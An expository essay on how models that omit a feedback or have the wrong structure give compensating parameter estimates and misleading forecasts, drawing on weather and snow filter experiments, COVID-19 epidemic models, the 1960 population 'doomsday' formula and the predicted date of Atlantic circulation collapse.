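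River models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The same total flow can come from rain running off the surface, from saturated ground, or from slow seepage. Many parameter sets then fit the total about equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*, study it with a method called flux mapping. They run two river models with at least a million parameter sets each, keep all runs that score close to the best one, and plot each run by the share of the flow that came from each of the three sources. They report that simply changing the formula for the score can change which runs survive and which sources those runs rely on. (This is batch calibration, but a filter that fits only the total has no more information about the sources.)

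### Filter experiments with imperfect models

Nobody knows the true parameters in a real application, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a model generates artificial data and a filter fits a faulty version of that model to the data.

Ruiz and Pulido (2015), in *Parameter Estimation Using Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation in the Presence of Model Error*, did this with SPEEDY, a simplified model of the global atmosphere. They generated six months of weather and took noisy measurements of it at 1,152 locations every six hours. The filter ran 50 copies of a version of the model in which they had altered twelve parameters. It could estimate only the three that control moist convection, the rise of warm, humid air that forms storm clouds, so the other nine stayed wrong.

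| Convection parameter | Value that generated the data | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adjustment | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Humidity near the ground | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entrainment (air mixing into clouds) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

These values depend little on where the filter starts. Ruiz and Pulido did four further runs, setting all three parameters initially to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and got almost the same estimates each time.

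They then held the three parameters constant and ran the filter again, with nine other parameters still wrong. The error in the estimated weather was almost the same with the true values as with the altered ones, but it was 6.7% lower with the filter's wrong estimates. They suggest that the convection parameters were probably cancelling errors from other parts of the model.

Estimating the parameters improved winds and upper-level temperatures but made humidity worse. The lowest layer was already too dry by 0.43 grams of water per kilogram of air, and this error grew to 0.47. When Ruiz and Pulido estimated the parameters from low-level humidity alone, low-level humidity improved, but everything else got worse and the parameters repeatedly took physically impossible values. Three parameters cannot correct errors throughout the atmosphere, so the observations that the filter uses to estimate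 them determine which errors they correct.

The snow experiment shows a different pattern. Su and colleagues generated a winter of snow data and gave two filters a measurement every two days. One filter used the right equation for snow cover, and the other used a different equation with a roughness parameter in place of the original parameter. They ran each filter with ten different lower limits on the parameter's spread.

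With the right equation, the final roughness estimates all lay between 1.70 and 1.96, reasonably close to the true 1.6. With the wrong equation, they rose steadily with the floor, from 0.0026 to 0.0362, a fourteenfold range. The errors in the snow amounts hardly reflected this difference. Across the five floors for which the paper reports them, the average error was 7.5 to 11.4 mm with the right equation and 8.6 to 8.9 mm with the wrong one, except for one setting where it was 20 mm. A modeller who looked only at the snow would have had little reason to prefer either equation and no reason to distrust the roughness value.

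The wrong model in the atmosphere experiment had a stable best-fitting parameter value, but in the snow experiment the noise setting largely determined the estimate. Su and colleagues tentatively suggest that a wrong structure weakens the link between observation and parameter, but caution that they tested only one simple structural error. The two results are closer than they look, because Ruiz and Pulido's estimates also varied with the assumed spread when they used the same conditional inflation as Su and colleagues. Their stable estimates came from a method that adjusts the spread as the filter runs.

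Compensation can also be slight. Zhang and colleagues gave their filter a climate model with an ocean heat capacity 10% too high and four other constants wrong by 1%. The filter estimated one parameter, whose true value was 28, at 28.1 when the rest of the model was correct and at 27.62 with these errors. The error in the estimated state rose from 0.23 to 0.35, compared with 5.42 when the filter could not adjust any parameters. The faults were wrong constants, like those in the atmosphere experiment, but the filter could not change them, so they affected the other parameters as a structural error would.

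Han, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigation of coupled model biases induced by dynamical core misfitting*, introduced a more structural fault by changing only the numerical method that steps the equations forward in time. All nine parameters that the filter could adjust started around their true values, so any lasting shift in these physical parameters was compensation for the numerical error. This compensation reduced the bias in the model's average climate.

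Shen, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Parameter Estimation Using Adaptive Observations Toward Maximum Total Variance Reduction*, used the Lorenz-96 model, a standard test case in which variables arranged in a ring influence their neighbours. Their data came from a two-scale version, where each slow variable also interacts with many small, fast ones. The fitted model had only the slow variables and a formula to stand in for the fast ones, so its parameters had no true values. They warn that using many observations to update a single global parameter changes it too much, because sampling errors in the covariances accumulate. Their filter therefore uses all the observations to update the state, but updates the parameters with only those that most reduce the parameters' variance. They report that this makes the state estimates more accurate. Selecting observations this way does not guarantee that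 the model is right about them.

### When compensation helps

Weather forecasters have good reason to want parameter compensation. In the atmosphere experiment, the wrong convection values improved forecasts up to ten days ahead, near the limit of predictability for large-scale weather, although humidity forecasts were worse for the first day. Ruiz and Pulido argue that a parameter in a realistic application has no true value, only an optimal one for a given purpose, such as short forecasts or a realistic climate. On that view, it is a mistake to call 0.50 "wrong". That seems right for someone who has to issue a forecast before the model can be rewritten.

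When a model is missing a part, the true value of a parameter can give a worse forecast than a filter's estimate. This happens in the toy system over a short enough horizon. The true share in year 11 is 0.588. The random-walk filter forecasts 0.614, and the filter without parameter noise forecasts 0.649. The model without the feedback, run with the true initial growth rate of 0.30, forecasts 0.694, the worst of the three.

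The benefit lasts only while the error that the parameter has absorbed stays about the same. That error is roughly constant over ten days of weather, and a forecasting centre can update its estimates every few hours. The benefit is also limited to quantities that the filter fitted, as the humidity results show. The estimate is not a measurement of the parameter, because it includes the absorbed error. *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), on a scheme for representing clouds smaller than a model's grid, warns that estimating parameters to improve the fit may hide errors in the equations. A good short forecast therefore also reduces the incentive to look for those errors.

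In the toy system, the absorbed error changes every year because the feedback strengthens as the share grows. The random-walk forecast is off by less than three percentage points after one year and by fifteen after three, and the forecast share exceeds 100% in year 14.

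## A missing feedback in epidemic models

Many epidemic models, like the toy system, leave out a balancing feedback. When deaths rise, people avoid crowds and governments close schools, which slows the spread of the disease until deaths fall and people start meeting again. Most models instead assume that people keep the same number of contacts throughout.

*Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) credits Capasso and Serio with the first epidemic model to include this feedback, in 1978. But among the models that forecast COVID-19 deaths, *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah, 2023) found only one that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

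### The compartment model

Epidemiologists often divide a population into compartments and write equations for the flows between them. One common model has five: susceptible (S), exposed (E, infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I), recovered (R) and dead (D).

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − (γ + δ)I

dR/dt = γI

dD/dt = δI

N is the living population. The transmission rate β combines how many contacts people have with how likely each contact is to pass on the disease. The other three parameters are the rates at which people become infectious (σ), recover (γ) and die (δ).

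The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/(γ + δ), is the average number of people one infectious person infects while everyone else is susceptible. If the infectious period is 10 days and few people die, a β of 0.3 a day gives an R₀ of about 3. The final epidemic size is the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end.

To add the missing feedback, the modeller lets β fall as deaths rise:

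β(t) = β₀e^(−ζδI)

Here δI is the number of deaths per day and ζ is how sensitive people are to them. With ζ = 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission to 61% of its normal level, and fifty reduce it to 8%. If ζ is zero, transmission is constant.

### Twenty US locations in the first wave

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) measured how leaving out this feedback affects the estimates. They fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020, before vaccines and the major variants. One model had constant transmission, and the other three included behaviour: the exponential model above, one that divides β₀ by (1 + ζδI), and a mixed model that combines the two.

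In most locations, deaths rose steeply and then fell slowly. The constant model's curve fell too fast, and each behavioural model fitted better than it did in at least 18 of the 20 locations. The constant model also gave a lower R₀ and a larger final epidemic than the mixed model in all 20.

| Constant model compared with mixed model | Median gap | Middle half of locations | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
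| Basic reproduction number | 1.26 lower | 0.91 to 1.97 | 0.15 to 2.67 |
| Final epidemic size, in percentage points | 2.96 higher | 1.58 to 6.22 | 0.64 to 7.87 |

This combination is odd, since a less contagious disease should infect fewer people.

### How one omission causes both errors

The error in R₀ comes from averaging. In the constant model, a higher β makes deaths both rise and fall faster. Fitting deaths that rise steeply but fall slowly therefore requires a rate that starts high and later drops. The best single rate lies between the early and late rates, so it is lower than the initial rate, which R₀ describes. The estimate of g in the toy system fell below 0.30 for the same reason.

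The error in the final size comes from how the epidemic ends. With constant transmission, infections decline only once too few people remain susceptible to sustain growth. If R₀ is 2, this happens when half the population has been infected. Many people are still infectious at that point and infect others, so the final size is about 80%. If R₀ is 3, the turning point comes at 67% and the final size is 94%. Epidemiologists call the difference between the turning point and the final size overshoot.

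Caution reduces the overshoot, because fewer people are infectious when the epidemic reaches the turning point. In these models, people resume their contacts as deaths fall, so the epidemic ends only when enough of them are immune to stop the disease from spreading at normal contact rates. With an R₀ of 3, the final size is therefore between 67% and 94% of the population, depending on how strongly people respond.

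Suppose that R₀ is really 3 and a strong response limits the final size to 75%. A modeller who leaves out the feedback might settle on an R₀ of 2. The lower R₀ makes the predicted epidemic smaller, but the constant model also has the full overshoot, so its final size is 80%. The modeller has underestimated how contagious the disease is and overestimated how many people will catch it. Because the lower R₀ and the full overshoot partly cancel, the error in final size can be small even if the error in R₀ is large.

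### What the final-size theorem proves

Pant and colleagues prove that caution can only reduce the final size if R₀ stays the same. Dividing the first equation by S and adding up over the whole epidemic gives

ln(S_end/S_start) = −(1/N)∫β(t)I dt

Each infected person is infectious for 1/(γ + δ) days on average, so the integral of I equals aN/(γ + δ), where a is the final size as a share of the population. Since β(t) never exceeds β₀, and nearly everyone is susceptible at the start,

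ln(1 − a) + R₀a ≥ 0

With constant transmission, the left side is zero. For R₀ above 1, it is positive for every a between zero and the constant model's final size, and negative for larger a. The behavioural model's final size therefore cannot be larger than the constant model's. The proof holds for any response that only lowers transmission, and assumes that the total population, including the dead, is fixed.

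But fitting the constant model to data gives a lower R₀, so the two models being compared no longer have the same R₀, and the theorem does not show that the fitted model must overestimate the final size. Pant and colleagues call the double bias "an inevitable mathematical consequence" of leaving out the feedback, which is a stronger claim than they prove. The evidence that both errors occur together comes from the fits and simulations.

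### Simulations with a known truth

Pant and colleagues simulated deaths with each behavioural model, using parameters based on Massachusetts and several values of ζ. They added a little noise, then fitted both the constant model and the behavioural model that had produced the data. The behavioural model recovered the true R₀ and final size, as expected. The constant model underestimated R₀ and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as ζ increased. The missing feedback can therefore cause both errors without any problem in the data.

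Other simulations have found the same error in R₀. In *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015), a model with a fixed contact rate gave an R₀ of 1.03 when the true value was 1.2. In *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025), models without behavioural change averaged a short rise and a long decline and estimated a reproduction number of about 1. These models fitted so badly that anyone who compared them with the data would have noticed the problem.

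### How far the US results go

Nobody knows the true R₀ in the 20 locations, so the gap of 1.26 is a difference between two models. Its size depends on how the modeller represents behaviour. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) fits three behavioural models to the first wave in nine cities and regions. One uses mobility data from Google, another moves people into a separate cautious group, and the third reduces transmission as reported deaths rise. The three models reproduce the course of deaths about equally well in most places, but their estimates of R₀ differ. The estimates are 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38 in London, and 4.20, 1.87 and 1.77 in Santiago de Chile. Gozzi and colleagues conclude that such estimates depend on the model's structure and should not be read as properties of the virus alone.

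Pant and colleagues also excluded 31 of the 51 locations they considered. Some had too few deaths, in others the wave had not clearly risen and fallen by July, and Colorado had a reporting error. These exclusions made the fits more reliable but removed places where deaths levelled off after the peak. A strong behavioural response can produce that pattern, so the excluded locations might have been informative.

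The data from Iowa and New York favoured the constant model, New York's by about 50 to 1. New York had strict measures and well-documented changes in behaviour, yet its deaths rose and fell fairly symmetrically. Pant and colleagues suggest that a very fast response may suppress transmission so quickly that it leaves no long tail. A constant model can therefore fit well even where people changed their behaviour a great deal.

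Finally, this was a batch fit to all 123 days. A filter with a constant transmission rate would probably estimate the rate close to its true value at first, while people were still behaving normally, and then lower the estimate as they became more cautious. By July it would have used the same data and should have reached a similar compromise.

### Forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead

A forecast of deaths is easier to check than an estimate of R₀, because the deaths are eventually counted. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 forecasts that research groups had submitted to a forecast hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They came from 61 models and covered weekly deaths in 57 locations, from one to 20 weeks ahead, between April 2020 and March 2021.

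On average, forecast errors grew by 8% for each additional week ahead. Curve-fitting models, machine-learning models and combinations of several models did better than ordinary compartment models for the first few weeks, but the order reversed beyond four or five weeks. Compartment models that reset their state before forecasting did best on average at both short and long horizons. Resetting means adjusting the model's current numbers of exposed and infectious people to recent data, as a filter's update also does.

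These are correlations, and groups that reset the state may have had better models in other ways. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, called SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. Its transmission rate is

β = β₀w / (1 + αf)^κ

where f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, w is the effect of the weather, and α and κ govern the strength of the response. Perceived risk follows actual deaths with a delay, which can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling. The model leaves out vaccines, variants, age groups and travel.

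Researchers calibrated SEIRb, an epidemic model with behavioural feedback, separately for 53 states and territories on 46 dates, each time using only the data up to that date, and compared 46,116 forecasts with the actual deaths. SEIRb had smaller errors than the median forecast across all models. It ranked among the top ten models at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. Without the behavioural feedback, it did worse than the median forecast and most individual models. Resetting the state helped for up to about eight weeks but made no notable difference after that.

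The comparison has some weaknesses. Rahmandad and colleagues designed SEIRb after the events it forecasts, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Epidemics in neighbouring states also rise and fall together, so the 46,116 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. But the two versions of the model differ only in the feedback, so hindsight about the rest of the model would have helped both.

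Jadbabaie and colleagues found something similar for reported cases. Their feedback model, with only three fitted parameters, predicted cases about as well as the CDC's combined forecast one, three and four weeks ahead, and became competitive at longer horizons.

### Why a re-estimated transmission rate works for only a few weeks

A modeller whose model omits the feedback can still re-estimate the transmission rate every week. The estimate then follows changes in people's behaviour, as in the random-walk filter, and may describe the present quite well. To make a forecast, though, the modeller has to assume a future rate, and usually assumes it will stay at its current value.

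A simple example, which ignores immunity, shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose weekly deaths d are multiplied each week by 2/(1 + d/100). Deaths double when there are very few of them, and caution stops the growth when they reach 100 a week. Suppose also that deaths have just risen from 33 to 50, a growth factor of 1.5. The table compares two forecasts from that point, one that continues the growth factor of 1.5 and one that repeats last week's deaths.

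| Weeks ahead | Actual deaths | Continued growth | Same as last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 113 | 50 |
| 4 | 94 | 253 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,281 | 50 |

One week ahead, the forecast using the re-estimated growth factor is more accurate than the forecast of no change. Two weeks ahead, the two forecasts are about equally far off. Eight weeks ahead, the forecast of continued growth is too high by a factor of almost 13, while the forecast of no change is too low by half.

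Rahmandad and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a forecast of no change beat many of the models on the hub. If each person infects more than one other, deaths rise until people become cautious. If each person infects far fewer than one other, deaths fall and people relax. This feedback keeps pulling the reproduction number towards 1, where deaths stay roughly constant.

Short forecasts of deaths also have the advantage of depending little on the future transmission rate. With an incubation period of 3 days and an infectious period of 10, as in the US study, the average person leaves the infectious compartment about 13 days after infection. Many of the people who will die in the next two weeks have therefore already been infected, so a good two-week forecast is mainly evidence that the model's estimate of current infections is accurate.

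Turning points are harder. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, evaluated seven international models, including their own. The median error in the date of peak deaths rose from 8 days for forecasts one week ahead to 29 days for forecasts eight weeks ahead. For models released in October 2020, the median error in cumulative deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after twelve. (The first figure is flattering, because most of a cumulative total has already happened when the forecast is made.)

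A more flexible transmission rate does not solve the problem. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) fitted several models to an outbreak with 316 cases, then used them to re-simulate the whole outbreak. A model whose transmission rate could vary freely over time gave about the same initial reproduction number as a behavioural model, but its simulated outbreaks averaged 471 cases and varied enormously. The behavioural model's simulations averaged 235 cases, which is closer to the actual number but still not very accurate.

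Mobility data do not solve the problem either, because they stop on the day of the forecast and the modeller has to guess how people will move after that. Gozzi and colleagues found that the model with a separate cautious group often did as well as or better than the one that used mobility data in four-week forecasts.

A model with the feedback still needs an estimate of how strongly people respond, and early data provide little information about this. At one death a day, a ζ of 0.05 reduces transmission by only 5%, so the constant and behavioural models make almost the same predictions. The difference becomes clear only after many more people have died.

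## Predicting the date of a runaway: world population and the Atlantic circulation

An epidemic model that leaves out a balancing feedback overestimates deaths a few weeks ahead. A model built around a reinforcing feedback can make a stranger error by predicting the date on which the system runs away. Researchers have published such dates for world population and the Atlantic circulation. They fitted their whole record at once instead of using a filter, but their error margins, like a filter's, assume that the equation is right.

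### A growth rate that rises with population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the standard equation for a population N:

dN/dt = aN

Here a is the growth rate per head, births minus deaths. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. That balancing feedback produces the same logistic curve as in the toy system, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans were different. People communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore made the growth rate rise with N:

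a = a₀N^(1/k)

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing by the power of N and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

where t₀ comes from the constant of integration. Solving for N gives the published formula:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

At time t₀ the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. If k is 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time. A population 64 years from t₀ doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the population never becomes infinite.

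Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years and fitted the formula by least squares. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% (root mean square), which is small for figures that go back so far. 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and they picked Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as the date.

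They also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their day, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own margin was about 10 years. Much of this improvement came from the date getting closer rather than from the accumulating evidence. Charlemagne had some 1,200 years to go, Elizabeth about 430 and Napoleon about 220, so the margin was always between roughly an eighth and a quarter of the remaining time.

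This follows from the formula. With k = 1, the growth rate per head is 1/(t₀ − t), so the predicted date is today plus one divided by the growth rate. At 2% a year the runaway is 50 years away, and at 1% it is 100 years away. A 10% error in the growth rate therefore causes an error of about 10% in the remaining time. The margin doesn't cover the possibility that the growth rate stops rising, in which case there would be no runaway date.

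Von Foerster and colleagues saw little risk in the extrapolation because it went only 4% beyond their last observation in time. Within that 4%, however, the formula takes the population from about three billion to infinity. They noticed that the formula fails for the distant past, where it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They made no such allowance for the future, and expected technology to keep pace with population for at least three more generations.

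It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the date. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to a real problem. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children. So they knew their equation lacked a balancing feedback, but they thought governments would have to supply it.

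### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The formula did well for three decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted date.

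The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The last column applies the same reasoning to newer data. With k = 1, the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t₀, so any two counts are enough to calculate a date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Runaway date from this count and the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | |
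| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 2048 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 2084 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 2100 |

In 1999 the formula's population estimate was only 8% too high, about its typical error over the previous two thousand years. By 2011 it was more than 50% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population. Refitting the same equation to recent data would have moved the predicted date 36 years later between 1999 and 2011, but each fit would still have produced a date.

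The predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed while researchers met in Vienna to discuss predictions of the end of the world. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports from the meeting that the forecast was "not entirely serious" but was a striking warning. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* programme listed "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" as one of its topics.

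Falling fertility is the balancing feedback that the equation lacked. In the Austrian newspaper report *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* (Tiroler Tageszeitung), the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that population grew so fast mainly because fewer children died. Once child mortality was low, that source of growth was largely used up. People also came to want fewer children, and surveys now find that people almost everywhere want about two. In Ediev's view, population growth already had a built-in "peoplo-stat".

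He still accepts that the reinforcing feedback may have been real, with larger populations producing more knowledge, which improved survival and allowed further growth. On this reading, von Foerster and colleagues correctly included that feedback but got the date wrong because they omitted another. A good fit to past data could therefore support the feedback they included without being evidence against the one they omitted.

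In a 2026 article in *Science*, described in the same newspaper, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mathematics is sound and that the mistake is to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. He argues that extrapolating a population decline is no safer. He calculates that if Japan's natural population decline of 0.77% a year applied to the whole world, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. At a constant 0.77%, about two million people would still be alive then, so the calculation must involve a further assumption that the newspaper doesn't mention. Birchenall gives the same warning about forecasts that progress in technology and AI will accelerate endlessly.

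### How one extra term removes the date

Could anyone have seen the missing feedback in 1960? A small calculation suggests that population counts alone would not have been enough. Take the growth equation with k = 1 and add a factor that slows growth as the population approaches an upper limit L:

dN/dt = (N²/K)(1 − N/L)

All three versions in the table start with 0.5 billion people in 1667 and reach 3 billion in 1967. Matching both figures requires a slightly smaller K when there is a limit.

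| Upper limit L | K (billion people × years) | Largest difference from the first curve, 1667 to 1967 | Population in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | | Infinite |
| 50 billion | 176 | 1% | 23 billion |
| 12 billion | 163 | 5% | 8.2 billion |

The curve with a limit of 12 billion stays within 5% of the runaway curve for three hundred years, which is less than the 7% scatter in the data. The change in K from 180 to 163 is little more than the standard error that von Foerster and colleagues reported for it. The larger K compensates for the missing limit, yet one curve ends in a runaway and the other in a population close to today's. (The limit of 12 billion benefits from hindsight, and falling fertility is more complicated than a fixed ceiling.)

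The limit has little effect at first, like caution early in an epidemic, and all the data come from that period. The runaway date depends entirely on the later period, when the equation allows N to grow without bound. More counts from before 1960 would have narrowed the margin of error around 2027, but would not have made it possible to tell which curve was right.

Even if we assume a runaway, a change in another parameter can compensate for a change in its date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that Johansen and Sornette fitted the formula to data up to 2000 with the date fixed in advance. They found exponents k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for 2030, 2040 and 2050, so moving the date by twenty years required only a modest change in the exponent.

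Yakovenko, a physicist, refits the record with newer data and finds that the formula describes only the period from 1700 to 2000. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extending the line from those three centuries gives a runaway in 2030, close to the original date. After 2000 the inverse population bends away from the line, so he replaces the formula with

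N = C/√((tₛ − t)² + τ²)

where C plays the role of K, tₛ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 this is almost the old formula, but τ keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The runaway becomes a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The new curve fits the counts up to 2023, when the population was 8.06 billion. But it is symmetrical about its peak, so its value 32 years after the peak must equal its value 32 years before. The steep decline comes from this symmetry and not from the data, which can't show how fast the world population would fall because it hasn't fallen yet. Yakovenko tests one alternative, a curve by Sergei Kapitza that levels off instead of falling. He rejects it because it puts the fastest growth in 2030, whereas growth in people per year had already peaked by about 2000. This is a good reason to reject Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't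 rule out a later or flatter peak, so the predicted peak in 2030 deserves some of the caution that the 2026 date did.

### A tipping date for the Atlantic circulation

The population forecast is easy to dismiss because nobody expects the population to become infinite. The date for the Atlantic circulation concerns an event that could happen, and the climate scientists and statisticians who predicted it used much more careful methods.

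The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold, deep water back south. The water sinks in the north because it is cold and salty. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so the water there sinks less easily and the circulation weakens further. Beyond some threshold, this feedback could shut the circulation down.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation would reach the threshold. Because instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, they used an indirect record, or fingerprint. This was the sea surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

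Writing X for this fingerprint, their model is

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

The last term is random noise, A and m are constants, and λ is a negative number that measures the distance to the threshold. Without noise, X can rest at two points, m + √(|λ|/A) and m − √(|λ|/A). The upper one is stable, so X returns there after a small disturbance. If a disturbance pushes X below the lower one, X keeps falling. As λ rises towards zero, the two points move together, and at zero they merge and disappear, leaving no stable point to stop X from falling. This is a saddle-node, or fold, bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ was constant until some year and then rose linearly towards zero.

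The method can estimate a date before any collapse because the approach to the threshold changes how X fluctuates. After a small disturbance X returns to the stable point at the rate

α = 2√(A|λ|)

As λ approaches zero, recovery takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. The variance of X, σ²/(2α), increases, and each month's value becomes more like the previous one. Estimating the variance and the correlation between months therefore gives α, and α²/4 gives A|λ|.

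Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated this quantity in moving 55-year windows and drew a straight line through the results. The line falls from 2.34 in 1924 to zero in 2057. As with the inverse population, the predicted date is where the extended line crosses zero. The last window is centered in the early 1990s, when the line had fallen only about halfway to zero.

They also fitted the equations directly to the monthly record by maximum likelihood, which gave 2065 with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. They obtained the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimating the date again from each. In every simulated record, the circulation therefore approaches a fold at a constant rate, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the real circulation has no threshold or approaches one unevenly.

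They gave reasons for these assumptions. Many different systems follow the same simple equation close to a fold, so the detailed physics may not matter. The circulation followed the predicted curve surprisingly well, even far from the threshold, in climate simulations where researchers slowly added fresh water to the Atlantic. The logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the main driver of warming, has risen almost linearly in the industrial period. The model also passed a standard check of its residuals, the differences between the data and the fit. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty and that a collapse might be only partial.

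One of their own checks gives some idea of how much larger the uncertainty is. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123, which is outside the original interval. The new interval ran from 2075 to 2288. Subtracting it three times gave 2068. They preferred the factor of two because it best matched more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004.

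### The date under other assumptions

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They first generated records from a linear model that has no threshold and cannot tip, adding a slow downward trend and noise that became more correlated over time, both of which can occur naturally. The maximum likelihood method produced a tipping date for every record, because it fits an equation that always ends in a collapse, which leaves only the date to be estimated.

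They then used models that do tip. When the data came from exactly the assumed equation, the maximum likelihood method did better than two simpler ones. Its estimated tipping dates were too early when the noise was correlated, and also when the data came from the Stommel-Cessi model, a simple model of the circulation that has a fold but follows a different equation away from it. The second result matters for Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's first argument, because folds look alike only near the threshold and most of the data come from further away.

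The residual check did not catch this error. The fitted model was wrong for the Stommel-Cessi data and gave a biased date, yet it passed the check about as well as it had for the real Atlantic record. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the date is right.

Ben-Yami and colleagues next applied the method to real data, varying the temperature record and the fingerprint. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used HadISST1, one of several reconstructions of past sea temperatures. With the same kind of fingerprint, a different reconstruction called ERSSTv5 moved the date past the year 3000, and with another fingerprint it moved past 4700. A third reconstruction comes in 200 versions that represent its uncertainty. For some fingerprints, almost a quarter of these versions gave no finite date. Overall, the dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

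Part of the problem comes from how researchers fill gaps in old records. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the procedure behind HadISST1 pulls values towards the average where data are scarce. The reconstructed early temperatures therefore vary too little, and the variance rises as coverage improves. The method treats rising variance as a sign that the threshold is getting closer. Of the reconstructions that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST1 showed variance rising over the whole period.

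The range from 2050 to infinity is not a probability distribution. Some of the fingerprints behind it may be poor, whereas Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had a reason for choosing theirs. But the experiments with artificial data do not depend on which fingerprint is best, and they show on their own that the interval from 2037 to 2109 is much too narrow.

Ben-Yami and colleagues do not conclude that the circulation is safe. They distinguish predicting a date from detecting a loss of stability, which is easier. In earlier work that allowed for uncertainty in the data, they still found that the circulation's fingerprints recover from disturbances more slowly than they used to, which means that the system has become less stable. Predicting a date also requires assuming that a threshold exists and that the circulation will keep approaching it at the same pace.

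### The debate since then

Climate simulations offer another test, because researchers can observe the collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in a complex climate model. The usual statistical warning signs depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. Ben-Yami and colleagues report a similar result for the maximum likelihood method, which could not accurately estimate the date from most 150-year windows of a simulated collapse. Van Westen and colleagues propose a physical indicator instead, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. They conclude from it that the real circulation is heading towards tipping, but the indicator does not give a date.

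Later work has not settled whether the Atlantic circulation has been weakening. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years in a simulation, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. They interpret the Gulf Stream's northward trend in satellite data since 1993 as indirect evidence of weakening. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) states the opposite view in its title.

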